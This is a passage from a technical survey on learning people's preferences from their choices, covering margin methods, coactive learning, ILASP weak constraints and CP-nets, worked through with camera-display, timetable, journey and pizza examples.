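|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Sampling | 0.465 |
| Likelihood | Linear relaxation | 0.474 |
| Margin, with the same Δ for every rival | Local search | 0.139 |
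| Margin, with the same Δ for every rival | Linear relaxation | 0.462 |
| Margin, with Δ counting the errors | Linear relaxation | 0.601 |

The local search is done by MaxWalkSAT, a standard program that changes one fact at a time. The linear relaxation makes the search much easier by letting facts be partly true, then rounds the result.

In a shorter workshop version, Huynh and Mooney report a spread of about 0.1 around the averages, which is large compared with the gain of 0.136 over the baseline. But some universities are harder than others, and the margin method with error counting beat the baseline at all four, by between 0.09 and 0.16. In the workshop version, they credit the gain to the max-margin approach, but the fuller results suggest that it came specifically from requiring larger margins over worse rivals. The margin method did no better than likelihood when it required the same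 margin over every rival.

On CiteSeer the margin method scored 0.934 and the baseline, a likelihood learner, scored 0.939, so they were about equally accurate. But the likelihood learner was much more sensitive to its settings. Its score fell from 0.939 after 10 iterations to 0.861 after 15 and 0.656 after 100, while the margin method stayed between 0.932 and 0.935 as C ranged from 1 to 10,000.

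### From facts to choices

The labels in WebKB record facts about pages, such as whether a page is a course page, so the learner can compare the observed labelling with every other labelling. In a log of displays, some alternatives would not have fit on the screen, so the learner must restrict its search to feasible displays.

If the search ignores the slot limit, the perceptron learns the limit as if it were a preference, as the log-linear model did. Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 4 and w₃ = 0, and an operator with a one-slot screen shows Alice's camera. A search that ignores the limit returns both cameras, worth 8. The update lowers w₁ by 1 and w₃ by 2, leaving weights of 3 and −2. One camera is now worth 3 and two are worth 2, so the search returns one camera and the weights stop changing instead of moving towards infinity. If the search respects the limit from the start, it returns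 one camera, the counts match those for the operator's choice, and the weights don't change.

Adding the slot limit to Huynh and Mooney's method is easy in principle. Their search is an integer program, a linear optimization problem with yes/no variables. Each camera would have one variable, and the limit would be a linear constraint that these variables add up to at most the number of slots. The program that picks displays after training should also include this constraint.

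The measure of error Δ also matters. Suppose the operator has two slots and shows only Alice's camera. The display with only Bob's camera differs from hers in two settings, so Huynh and Mooney's constraint requires its value to be at least 2 lower. But the two displays have identical counts and therefore equal value under any weights. The constraint can then be met only by setting the slack ξ to 2, and with that much slack, weights of zero satisfy all the other constraints too, so the learner learns nothing from her choice.

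If Δ is instead the difference in the number of cameras shown, the Bob display no longer has to score lower than the chosen display. The blank screen and the two-camera display each have to score at least 1 lower, which gives w₁ ≥ 1 and −w₁ − 2w₃ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 1 and w₃ = −1, the same ratio as in the previous section's margin calculation. Preference rules often involve interchangeable objects like these.

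### When the user only improves on a proposal

All of these methods assume that the operator's display is the best one available, but an operator in a hurry might fix only the most annoying thing about the display in front of her. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed a method for this weaker kind of evidence. In each round, the software proposes the outcome that is best under its current weights, and the user returns one she likes better. Each round therefore gives a single comparison, between the proposal and the correction, and the user may have considered only a few of the alternatives.

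The update is the perceptron's, with the correction in place of the best choice:

new w = old w + features of the correction − features of the proposal.

To analyse the algorithm, Shivaswamy and Joachims measure how much of the possible improvement the user's correction achieves. If the proposal is worth 9 to her, her correction 16 and the best outcome 25, the correction achieves 7/16 of the possible improvement. They assume that in each round t she achieves at least a fraction α of the possible improvement, minus a shortfall ξₜ. The algorithm doesn't need α as an input.

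*Regret* is the total value lost by showing the proposals instead of the best outcomes. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a bound on the average per round, which in terms of the total says that

regret after T rounds ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/α + 2R‖w*‖√T/α,

where w* contains the user's true weights, ‖w*‖ is its length as a vector, and no outcome's feature vector is longer than R. If the user has no shortfalls, the total grows at most with the square root of T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. They also show that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

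The proof uses the fact that the proposal was the best outcome under the current weights, so the correction scores no higher under them. An update therefore never points in the direction of the current weights, so the squared length of the weight vector grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds its length is at most 2R√T. The inner product of the learned and true weights equals the total of all the user's improvements, and it can't exceed the product of the two lengths, 2R√T‖w*‖. Each improvement is at least a fraction α of the regret in that round, minus the shortfall, which gives the bound.

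The bound assumes that the user's values are a weighted sum of known features and that the software finds the best outcome under its weights. It can also be very loose. Suppose there are ten firefighters at one fire, ample screen space, and an operator whose true weights are 9 for coverage and −1 for redundancy. Showing k cameras is worth 10k − k² to her, so five are best, with a value of 25, and none or ten are worst, with a value of 0. Even if she always returns the best display, the bound on the average regret is 1,640/√T. Regret can't exceed 25 in any round, so the bound is uninformative for the first 4,300 rounds. If the designer counts pairs of cameras in tens, the bound falls to 362/√T and becomes informative after about 210 rounds, although her tastes are the same.

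The choice of units affects the algorithm's behaviour as well as the bound. Suppose the current weights are 5 and −2, so the software shows two cameras, and the operator adds a third. The number of ordered pairs rises from 2 to 6, and the update changes the weights to 6 and 2. The software now fills the screen with ten cameras, which are worth no more to her than a blank screen. Lowd and Domingos met the same problem in Markov logic. For one collection of citations, they estimated that the variance of the counts was over 600,000 times as large for some statements as for others. One of their remedies divides each weight's step size by the number of true ground versions of its statement.

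Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether people's corrections are improvements. In an earlier study, 16 students had answered questions using Google. Moving the results they clicked to the top of the list improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%, as judged by five human assessors. Their tests of the algorithm used simulated users. In a web-search test with imperfect feedback, the perceptron had lower regret over most of the run than a support vector machine for rankings, and it took 30 minutes while the support vector machine took about 20 hours. The perceptron's average regret levelled off above zero, as the shortfall term in the bound allows.

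If the operator cares about something that no feature describes, such as whether a video is shaky, her corrections can't teach the software about it. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by letting users criticize an example, which can add to the learner's features.

### Learning with an approximate solver

The proof of the regret bound fails if the software proposes an outcome that isn't the best under its own weights, because the user's correction may then score higher than the proposal under those weights, and the weight vector can grow faster than the proof allows. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, study problems in which the best solution can't be found or the expert makes only small, local improvements. They derive a bound on the expert's average effort with the coactive perceptron, which was quite effective in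 their experiments.

Margin methods are sensitive to the kind of approximation the solver makes. *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable* (Finley and Joachims, 2008) distinguishes solvers that search too few outcomes from solvers that search too many. A greedy search that switches on one camera at a time searches too few, so it can miss a rival that beats the observed outcome, and training then stops too early. A linear relaxation searches too many because it also considers outcomes in which a camera is half on. Training with it enforces all the real constraints, up to the slack, along with some unnecessary ones that may make the weights worse.

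Finley and Joachims compared solvers on six datasets in which each example can have several labels. On one dataset of news articles, training with loopy belief propagation, a message-passing method, produced a model that got 15.8% of labels wrong, the same as always predicting one fixed set of labels. Relaxation gave more consistent results when it was also used in training. On a dataset of yeast genes, a model trained with an exact solver got 20.2% of labels wrong when it predicted with the same solver and 45.9% when it predicted with a relaxation, which left 84% of the labels undecided. A model trained with the relaxation got about 20.5% wrong with either solver.

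In Huynh and Mooney's results, the score also depended heavily on the solver used after training. The same learned weights scored 0.601 on WebKB with the relaxation but only 0.168 with MaxWalkSAT.

Training with a solver that is only slightly worse than exact may do little harm. Finley and Joachims trained with one designed to return outcomes with about 90% of the best score, then predicted with an exact solver. On five of the six datasets, the error was within two percentage points of the error after exact training. On the sixth, which was artificial, it rose from 6.9% to 13.2%.

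Redundancy rules are hard to handle with relaxation. With three firefighters at a fire and a screen with at least two slots, the relaxed solver can set all three cameras to one half. Each contributes half of the coverage weight, but two half-shown cameras don't count as a pair in the relaxed program, so the redundancy penalty never applies. This solution scores 1.5 × w₁, or 6 with the published weights, whereas the best real display scores 4. Finley and Joachims found that training with a relaxation tends to produce weights that favour whole-number solutions, but for these two rules, no positive w₁ and negative w₃ would make showing one camera score higher than half-showing all three. Learning such weights would require an exact solver, such as Brafman and Engel's counting method where it applies, or a relaxation that excludes the half-shown cameras.

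## Learning the rules themselves: interview timetables and journeys

So far, a designer has written the condition of every rule and the software has only had to find the weights. The designer of the coverage rule, for example, already knew that it matters whether a firefighter is at a fire. An observer who doesn't know what a person cares about has to find the conditions too. In inductive logic programming, software searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. One such system, ILASP, can learn preference rules.

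### Programs with ranked solutions

ILASP learns rules written in answer set programming, a language in which the programmer describes a problem in logic and a solver finds its solutions, called *answer sets*. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) uses the example of an academic who interviews applicants. She can take any combination of nine slots, three on each of three days, so the program has 2⁹ = 512 answer sets, one for each possible timetable.

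Unlike a hard constraint, a *weak constraint* excludes none of the solutions but ranks them. For example:

:~ assign(D, S), type(D, S, c1). [1@2, D, S]

The condition is that the academic has an interview for course c1 in slot S on day D. The bracket gives a penalty of 1, at priority level 2, for each such combination of day and slot. The solver adds up the penalties at each level and looks for the lowest total at the highest level, using lower levels only to break ties. No advantage at level 1 can therefore make up for a single extra penalty at level 2, whereas in Brafman's language enough small advantages can outweigh a large one.

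The list at the end of the bracket controls what the solver counts. With D and S in the list, it counts interviews; with only D, it would count days with at least one such interview. A shortened list would also solve the problem of the second camera at a fire. A weak constraint with weight −4 that lists only the fire gives the same reward whether the fire has one camera on the screen or several, which no redundancy weight could achieve. Law and colleagues' learner doesn't search over such shortened lists, so the designer would have to supply a definition of "a fire with a camera on it" as background knowledge.

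### Why acceptable solutions are not enough

The first version of ILASP learned from positive examples, which should be answer sets of the learned program, and negative examples, which should not be. It can learn hard constraints from these examples. But a weak constraint never changes which timetables are answer sets, so a program fits the examples equally well with or without it. Since ILASP searches for the shortest program that fits, it would leave the weak constraint out.

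The academic's favourite timetable is therefore of little use as a positive example, because it shows only that this timetable was possible. Labelling the other 511 timetables as negative would be worse. The learner would look for hard constraints that forbid all of them, and the program would have no solutions left if her favourite became unavailable.

Law and colleagues instead added *ordering examples*, in which one partial solution is preferred to another. A partial solution lists some things that a solution must include and some that it must not, and leaves the rest open. A *brave* ordering requires at least one pair of complete solutions matching the two descriptions to be in the stated order, and a *cautious* ordering requires every such pair to be.

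Suppose there are only two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday. The first description has interviews in both Monday slots and none on Tuesday. The second has interviews in the first slot of each day and leaves the other two slots open, so it matches four timetables. An academic who wants interviews on as few days as possible prefers the first description to all four timetables, so her preference satisfies the cautious ordering. An academic who wants as few interviews as possible prefers the first description to the three timetables with more than two interviews, but is indifferent between it and the one with exactly two, so her preference satisfies only the brave ordering.

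### Searching for short rules

The user of ILASP specifies which conditions, weights and priority levels a rule may contain, and the software lists every rule that fits. The interview example has 184 candidate rules, which gives more than a million sets of up to three. The only weights allowed are 1 and −1, so the learner has to find the conditions and their order of importance but hardly any numbers. This is almost the reverse of the learner's task in Markov logic.

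The 2015 version, ILASP2, starts with the set of rules that has the fewest conditions while satisfying the positive examples and the brave orderings. It then uses a solver to look for a *violating pair*, two timetables that match a cautious ordering but that the rules put in the wrong order. If there is one, ILASP2 records the pair, excludes every set of rules that makes the same mistake, and searches again. The margin learner in the previous section similarly added the worst rival to its constraints and solved again.

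Excluding reasons instead of single hypotheses saves a lot of work. The original ILASP took 486 seconds to learn the rules of sudoku, which are all hard constraints, because it first found 332,437 sets of rules that violated the negative examples. ILASP2 needed nine reasons and took 0.69 seconds.

Law and colleagues prove that ILASP2 is sound and complete, meaning that if it terminates, it returns exactly the shortest sets of rules that satisfy all the examples. It always terminates if the background knowledge and candidate rules have finitely many ground rules. This doesn't guarantee that ILASP2 recovers the academic's real preferences. If a shorter set of rules also fits her comparisons, ILASP2 will return that set instead.

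### Ten comparisons of timetables

To test ILASP2, Law and colleagues drew 100 sets of one to three weak constraints at random from the 184 candidates and treated each set as the preferences of a simulated academic. From these preferences they generated ordered pairs of partial timetables, with five to nine of the nine slots specified, and they repeated the test with 20 different collections of examples for each academic. They measured accuracy as the share of all pairs of complete timetables on which the learned rules agreed with the true ones. Accuracy reached about 90% with around ten examples, although there are 130,816 pairs of different complete timetables.

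This is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The true preferences were always on the list the learner searched, and the examples contained no mistakes. The experimenters also used the true preferences to label each ordering as cautious or only brave. Someone watching a real academic would not know whether her preference held for every way of filling the open slots.

Examples were useful only when they specified more than half of the slots, and accuracy peaked when they specified about 90%. A vaguer cautious ordering covers more pairs but is less likely to be true.

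### Journeys and ties

ILASP's *Ordering Examples*, a page of the system's manual, describes a traveller choosing between journeys, each made up of several legs. From a set of comparisons, ILASP learns three weak constraints. In order of priority, they are:

1. Walk through as few high-crime areas as possible (those rated above 3 on a scale from 0 to 5).
2. Take as few buses as possible.
3. Walk as short a distance as possible.

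The manual gives four journeys, which these rules rank as follows:

| Journey | High-crime walks | Buses | Metres walked | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 500 m, then bus | 0 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| Bus, then bus (c) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2= |
| Bus, then bus (d) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2= |
| Bus, then walk 1,000 m | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 4 |

A bus through a high-crime area incurs no penalty under the first rule. Priorities don't allow trade-offs, so the rules can be extreme, and this traveller would walk 20 kilometres through safe streets to avoid one bus ride.

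Law, Russo and Broda (2016), in *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples*, tested this kind of learning on journeys from a traffic simulator, with crime ratings assigned at random. They again invented 100 sets of preferences. Each training example paired one of the best available journeys with a worse alternative, so the data were best choices split into comparisons. Accuracy levelled off at about 85% after roughly 20 examples.

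Many of the mistakes concerned ties, because a learner given only strict preferences gets no evidence that two journeys are equally good. When Law and colleagues replaced half the examples with pairs that the traveller valued equally, accuracy rose to about 93% after 40 examples. A record of choices doesn't supply such pairs, because a traveller who values two journeys equally still has to take one, and then appears to prefer it.

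The 2016 paper also introduced a faster version of the learner, which adds an example to its working set only when its current rules get that example wrong. With 200 examples, it was over a hundred times as fast as ILASP2.

### Wrong comparisons

These versions of ILASP required every example to fit, so one mistaken comparison could mislead them or leave them without an answer. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, give each example a penalty and have the learner minimize

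length of the rules + total penalty of the examples that don't fit.

If each example has a penalty of 1, a rule with three conditions has to correct more than three comparisons to be worth adding. In the journey task, accuracy stayed above 90% when 20% of the comparisons were wrong and fell to just under 80% when 40% were wrong.

Law and colleagues also used data from real people. Sixty people had each compared all 45 pairs of ten cars. ILASP learned from the comparisons among nine of the cars and predicted those involving the tenth with an accuracy of 0.863. A support vector machine had scored 0.832 in an easier test, in which the missing pairs often followed from the others. For one person, ILASP learned preferences for hybrids, automatic sedans, small engines, and sedans in general, in that order of priority. On rankings of ten kinds of sushi, its accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.81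 for the best other method.

These results are good evidence that short prioritized rules describe people's tastes fairly well. But the participants had compared or ranked everything. If each had just picked a favourite car, the choice would have settled only nine of the 45 comparisons.

*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) describes the method behind the 2018 system and its successor. When a hypothesis doesn't fit an example, the software works out which rules a hypothesis would have to contain or leave out to fit it. It can often apply the same restriction to similar examples without repeating the analysis.

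### One timetable against 511 others

Suppose an academic can choose from all 512 timetables, and her best choice is one interview a day, all for course c2. A single cautious ordering can't express that this timetable is better than every other. The first description in the ordering can list the chosen timetable in full, but the second would have to match only timetables that differ from it in at least one slot, which a partial solution can't express. Leaving all the slots open doesn't work either, because the second description then matches the chosen timetable too, and no timetable is better than itself.

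One solution is to use nine cautious orderings, one for each slot. Each compares her timetable with all those that differ from it in that slot. Every rival differs in at least one slot, so together the orderings cover all 511. Another solution needs only one cautious ordering. It uses the *contexts* that Law and colleagues introduced in 2016. A context is a small program attached to one side of an example, and it can contain hard constraints. If the second side's context forbids only the chosen timetable, the other 511 remain on that side. A context can also contain the limits that applied when she chose, such as a room that was closed on Tuesday, so that the learner doesn't treat them as preferences. The experiments described above don't use cautious orderings in this way, but the definitions allow it.

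Ties cause more trouble. Suppose the academic, as in Law and colleagues' example, wants first to minimize interviews for course c1 and then to minimize crowding within a day. The c1 interviews are in one slot on Monday and one on Wednesday. She can avoid them and have at most one interview a day in 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 ways, counting free days, and none of these 36 timetables has any penalties. Whichever one she chooses is optimal, but it ties with the other 35, so the claim that it beats every other timetable is false.

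Later versions of ILASP also accept "at least as good as" in an ordering. The cautious ordering would then be true, but the empty set of rules would also satisfy it, like the trivial value function in the first section, and a learner that minimizes hypothesis length would return that empty set. Adding a brave ordering, "better than at least one timetable", excludes the empty set. The shortest rule that fits is then the one against c1 interviews, which has two conditions. The rule against crowded days needs three, and the learner leaves it out because the first rule already explains the choice. To learn the rule about crowding, it would need another choice, for example from a week when she can't avoid crowded days.

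### Sampling the rivals

An observer could avoid these complications by comparing the chosen solution with a random sample of worse ones, as in the journey experiment. Sampling loses little there because a journey planner offers only a few alternatives, but it can lose a lot when there are many possible solutions.

Suppose a fire has twenty firefighters, the screen has ample space, and the operator shows exactly five cameras. Only 0.6% of the roughly one million possible displays have fewer than five cameras. If the observer samples 100 worse displays at random, there is a 55% chance that all of them have more than five. The single rule "show as few cameras as possible" then explains every comparison, and a learner that prefers short rules may well return it, even though using it to choose a display would produce a blank screen.

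A search for violating pairs would find the mistake immediately, because the blank screen is the best display under the learned rule, but the operator rejected it. As with margin learning, the learner needs an optimizer to interpret an optimized choice, which supports Brafman's prediction.

Sampling has an advantage when people make mistakes. If someone chooses the display that is second best under the true rules, the true rules violate a strict cautious ordering against all rivals and receive the same penalty as rules that rank the display last. With separate comparisons, the penalty grows with the number of sampled rivals that rank above the choice, so near misses receive smaller penalties.

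### Recent work

Researchers still learn weak constraints mostly from pairs. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, use ILASP to approximate neural networks that predict people's tastes in recipes. Their dataset has 210 comparisons from each of 54 people. ILASP learns from the network's predictions, so its rules describe the network and match the person's tastes only as far as the network does. ILASP's running time grows exponentially with dataset size, so they reduce the number of features to keep it manageable.

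FastLAS, a faster relative of ILASP, can't learn weak constraints from orderings. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) explains that the user first has to turn an ordering task into a classification task. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) presents a method that also learns from comparisons between two complete solutions, then uses a solver to build new ones. The method learns the weights of objectives that someone has already defined.

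In *Learning MAX-SAT from Contextual Examples for Combinatorial Optimisation*, Kumar, Kolb and colleagues (2022) learn from single solutions instead of pairs. Each solution is labelled by whether it worked well enough in its context. For example, the solution might be a hospital roster and the context a day when one nurse was on leave. Because the labels depend on quality and not just on whether the solution was allowed, they can be used to learn soft constraints, which play the same role as weak constraints.

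A solution can be rejected because it breaks a rule or because a better one exists, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. Suppose a hospital is closed for the second shift, and a roster with one nurse on the first shift is acceptable but a roster with two is not. There may be a rule against two nurses, or two may be allowed but wasteful. Kumar and colleagues therefore learn the hard and soft constraints together. They prove that enough representative examples lead to good solutions in new contexts. In their experiments, a local search matched the quality of a more exact method in a fraction of the time. A log of best choices would contain only acceptable rosters, so someone would still have to provide unacceptable ones. The method also needs a record of each context, and the paper leaves learning without one to future work.

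## Sold items and pizza orders: learning conditional preferences from best choices

A pizzeria records what its customers order, but rarely what they considered and turned down. Someone would have to convert each order into comparisons before ILASP could learn from such a record. Researchers working with *CP-nets* (conditional preference networks) have developed methods that learn directly from the orders.

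### A customer's taste in pizza

A CP-net is a set of preference rules without numbers, organized as a graph with one node for each feature. An arrow from one feature to another means that the person's preference about the second depends on the setting of the first, and the first is then a *parent* of the second. Each feature also has a table with one rule for every combination of its parents' settings. Siler (2017), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices*, a master's thesis, uses pizza toppings as an example. With one missing rule filled in, the customer's preferences are:

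| Topping | Parents | When the customer wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | none | always |
| Peppers | pepperoni | if the pizza has pepperoni |
| Mushrooms | pepperoni, peppers | if the pizza has neither |

Pepperoni has one rule, peppers two and mushrooms four, so there are seven in all.

Each rule compares two pizzas that differ in only one topping. Comparisons between pizzas that differ in several toppings come from chaining these rules. For example, this customer always wants pepperoni and doesn't want mushrooms with it. Adding pepperoni to a pizza with only mushrooms improves it for her, and then removing the mushrooms improves it again, so she prefers a pizza with only pepperoni to one with only mushrooms.

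No chain connects the pizza with all three toppings to the one with only pepperoni, so the net doesn't rank them. Each is one change away from her favourite, and without numbers we can't tell which change is worse. The net does rank the other 27 pairs of the eight possible pizzas.

Finding the favourite is easy as long as the arrows don't form a loop. A procedure called the *forward sweep* goes through the features, parents first, and gives each one its preferred setting. Here it adds pepperoni and peppers and leaves out mushrooms. If the kitchen has run out of pepperoni, the sweep leaves it off and continues with the other toppings, which gives a pizza with only mushrooms.

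An observer who knows the arrows can reverse this reasoning and infer rules from the customer's order. If her favourite is pepperoni and peppers, she wants pepperoni, she wants peppers when there is pepperoni, and she doesn't want mushrooms when the pizza has both. The observer learns one rule from each table, or three of the seven. The other four concern pizzas without pepperoni or without peppers, which she never orders when everything is in stock.

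### Counting sold items

In *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items* (2014), Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini asked what a shop can learn from a list of sold items if each item was the best one for its buyer. Buyers have different tastes, so the paper describes them all with a single *probabilistic CP-net*. This has the same arrows as an ordinary CP-net, but each rule comes with the probability that a buyer has that preference. To generate a buyer, one draws each rule independently.

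One of the paper's examples has two features, a and b, which we can treat as anchovies and basil. A buyer prefers anchovies with probability 0.3. A buyer wants basil with probability 0.1 if the pizza has anchovies and with probability 1 if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 customers, 300 will order anchovies, and 30 of those will add basil. The other 700 will order basil without anchovies, and nobody will order a plain pizza.

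The forward sweep looks up exactly one rule for each feature. Since the rules are independent, the probability that a particular pizza is a buyer's favourite is a product:

P(favourite is o) = product, over the features, of the probability that a buyer prefers o's setting of that feature, given o's settings of its parents.

For anchovies with basil, this is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The same formula defines a *Bayesian network*, a probability model in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The sold items are therefore random draws from a Bayesian network whose tables contain the probabilities of the rules. If the shop knows the arrows, it can estimate those probabilities by counting. Of the 300 pizzas sold with anchovies, 30 had basil, so the shop estimates that rule's probability as 30/300 = 0.1.

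This is an exception to Brafman's conjecture. Every order results from optimization, yet the learner needs only the counting that statisticians already used for Bayesian networks. Counting works because all the customers chose from the same full menu and a single rule determines each setting in the favourite. It also works when the choices contain no errors. Everyone who leaves out anchovies takes basil, so the estimate is 1, whereas a weight in a log-linear model would have grown without bound.

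When anchovies run out, the shop has to leave that day's orders out of its estimate for anchovies, as it does with the soup-only evenings, but it can use them to learn other rules. Suppose the preference for olives depends on whether the pizza has any other topping. Nobody orders a plain pizza from the full menu, so ordinary sales can't show whether customers would want olives on one. In a week without basil, the 70% of customers who don't want anchovies would have neither topping, and their orders would show whether they want olives. Bigot and colleagues give the general formula, which counts only the items sold under the relevant restriction and assumes that the shortage doesn't change customers' tastes.

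### An arrow that sales cannot show

So far the shop has known which topping depends on which. If it doesn't, the sales counts may fit more than one answer. Bigot and colleagues reverse the arrow in their example, so that anchovies depend on basil. A buyer now wants basil with probability 0.73, whatever else is on the pizza. She wants anchovies with probability 0.041 if there is basil and 1 if there isn't. This gives the same sales as before. Out of 1,000 customers, 730 order basil, about 30 of those add anchovies, and the other 270 order anchovies alone.

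A third explanation also fits, in which nobody's taste for one topping depends on the other, but the pizzeria has three kinds of customer: 70% who like only basil, 27% who like only anchovies and 3% who like both. A probabilistic CP-net can't describe this group, because it draws the rules independently and here customers who like anchovies usually dislike basil. Bigot and colleagues leave such links between rules to future research.

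The three explanations differ once the pizzeria restricts the menu:

| Explanation of the sales | Share with basil if every pizza has anchovies | Share with basil if anchovies run out | Share with anchovies if basil runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil depends on anchovies | 10% | 100% | 30% |
| Anchovies depend on basil | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| Three kinds of customer | 73% | 73% | 30% |

A pizzeria that expects to run out of basil will need anchovies for either 300 or all of its next 1,000 pizzas, but it cannot determine which from ordinary orders, no matter how many it has.

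The problem doesn't arise if the shop knows the order in which customers decide. Bigot and colleagues point out that an online configurator often asks about the options in a fixed sequence, and that it is reasonable to assume, at least as an approximation, that preferences follow it. If the shop doesn't know the order, it can ask a sample of customers whether they would like basil on a pizza with anchovies, and whether they would like it on one without. If equal shares say yes, the preference for basil doesn't depend on anchovies, and Bigot and colleagues would then point the arrow the other way, making anchovies depend on basil. With three kinds of customer, reversing the arrow would be a mistake. The share saying yes would be 73% for each question, but asking about anchovies with and without basil would also give equal shares, of 30%.

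Their experiments avoid the question by giving the learner the correct arrows. The learner starts with every probability at 1/2 and updates the relevant rules after each observed item:

new probability = old probability + η × (1 or 0 − old probability),

where the 1 or 0 records whether the buyer chose the setting in question. The step size η is 1 divided by the number of times the learner has updated that rule, which makes the estimate equal to the observed frequency. In one version of the experiment, each observation was the favourite item of a simulated buyer. In another, the learner generated two items from its current model and found out which of them was more often a favourite, then updated only if its model had them in the wrong order. Bigot and colleagues ran 500 trials each with 5, 10 and 15 features and report a good approximation to the true model after about 70 observations.

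They don't define "good", and the figure must depend on the rule. After 70 sales, the standard error of a probability near one half is about 0.06 for a feature without parents, but about 0.19 for a rule that applies to only a tenth of the sales. The experiments also involved no real buyers, so they show how fast the frequencies settle when the model is right, but not whether real preferences are independent in the way the model requires.

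### Learning from shortages

Siler's thesis is about a single customer and makes full use of restricted menus. Each observation has two parts: the settings that were fixed in advance, and the best outcome that includes them. From these the algorithm has to find both the arrows and the rules. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty net.
2. Take a feature that is not yet in the net and try to give it a table with no parents. If that fails, try each single parent, then each pair, and so on up to a chosen limit. Only features already in the net can be parents, which prevents loops.
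3. To test a set of parents, go through the observations in which the feature was free. For each one, write down a rule that prefers the chosen setting, given the parents' settings in that outcome. If two observations would produce opposite rules, reject the set of parents.
4. When a set of parents passes, add the feature to the net. Continue until every feature is in the net or none of the remaining ones will fit.

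Suppose the customer with the seven rules places four orders:

| Order | Fixed in advance | Toppings on the pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | pepperoni, peppers |
| 2 | no pepperoni | mushrooms |
| 3 | no pepperoni, but peppers on every pizza | peppers |
| 4 | no peppers | pepperoni |

After order 1, no topping needs a parent. According to the learned net, she always prefers a pizza with pepperoni and peppers and without mushrooms. Order 2 contradicts this, because she could have had peppers and left them out. Making pepperoni a parent of peppers resolves the conflict. Pepperoni is also the only parent mushrooms need, because she had them only when there was no pepperoni.

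Order 3 contradicts that, since it also had no pepperoni but she left out the mushrooms. The algorithm next tries peppers as the only parent, which fits all three orders. Order 4 contradicts this too, because she left out mushrooms on a pizza without peppers. The algorithm then tries both parents and recovers all seven rules. At least four orders were needed, because the table for mushrooms has four rules and each order can reveal at most one of them.

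The algorithm never has to undo an earlier decision. Siler proves that it always finds a net if one exists that fits all the observations, has no loops and stays within the limit on parents. Suppose the algorithm got stuck with some features left over. The net that fits has no loops, so in that net at least one leftover feature has no parents among the others. All its parents are already in the learned net. With those parents its table would pass the test, so the algorithm could add it and was not stuck.

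The learned net also makes each observed outcome the only best one under its restrictions. For n features, m observations and at most k parents per feature, the running time grows at most in proportion to m·n^(k+3). The algorithm runs for up to n rounds and considers up to n features in each. For each feature, it tries about n^k sets of parents, and testing each set takes up to m·n steps. With a limit of two parents, doubling the number of toppings can make the algorithm 32 times slower. This is manageable, but an exponential algorithm would become unusable after a few more toppings.

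### Why not convert the orders into pairs?

Most earlier algorithms for learning CP-nets took comparisons between two outcomes as input. Like an operator's choice among twenty cameras, an order from a menu of twenty free toppings implies more than a million such comparisons, and each additional topping doubles the number. Siler therefore considers it intractable to convert orders into all the comparisons they imply, and points out that sampling the comparisons would lose information.

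CP-nets are also harder to learn from comparisons between arbitrary outcomes than from best choices. To check whether a CP-net agrees with a comparison, software may have to search through a huge number of chains, and Bigot and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even when the arrows don't form a loop. To check a best choice, it only has to run the forward sweep. In *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) prove that learning CP-nets from comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. Their own algorithm succeeds under certain assumptions about the comparisons. Siler's algorithm adapts it and doesn't need those assumptions.

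However, the conversion need not be exponential if the learner considers only nets without loops. The learner then needs just one comparison for each free feature, between the chosen outcome and the same outcome with that feature changed. These imply the other comparisons, because one can turn any other permitted pizza into the chosen one by correcting its toppings one at a time, parents first, and each correction is an improvement. With twenty free toppings, the learner needs 20 comparisons instead of more than a million. Siler's test of a set of parents uses exactly this information. The observer can select these 20 comparisons only by treating the order as a best choice.

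### Five orders or eighty

Siler tested the algorithm on 100 simulated customers, each with a randomly generated CP-net with ten yes/no features and at most two parents per feature. For each customer, the algorithm learned from sets of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 best choices. In one version, each feature was equally likely to be free, fixed at yes or fixed at no, so the customer chose about three features on average. In the other, meant to resemble a pizzeria with occasional shortages, each feature had a 10% chance of being fixed.

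Siler measured success by counting how many of the true net's comparisons the learned net also contained. A second measure also penalized comparisons that appeared only in the learned net. The baseline was another randomly generated net, unrelated to the customer.

With the smallest sets of choices, the algorithm did worse on average than the random net, except on the second measure with lightly restricted choices. Part of the reason may be that the algorithm rarely has to add arrows to fit a few choices, and a net with few arrows ranks few pairs of outcomes. A net with ten features and no arrows ranks only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, about 11%. Missing rules were probably a smaller problem, because filling them in at random improved the results only marginally.

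As the sets grew, the algorithm approached the true nets faster when the choices were heavily restricted, and with the larger sets it came close to them. Siler explains that a lightly restricted choice is more informative on its own but often repeats what earlier choices revealed. A customer who can choose nine features reveals nine rules, whereas one who can choose only three reveals at most three. But with a 10% chance of fixing each feature, about 35% of the choices have no restrictions at all, so a set of 80 contains about 28 copies of the same favourite.

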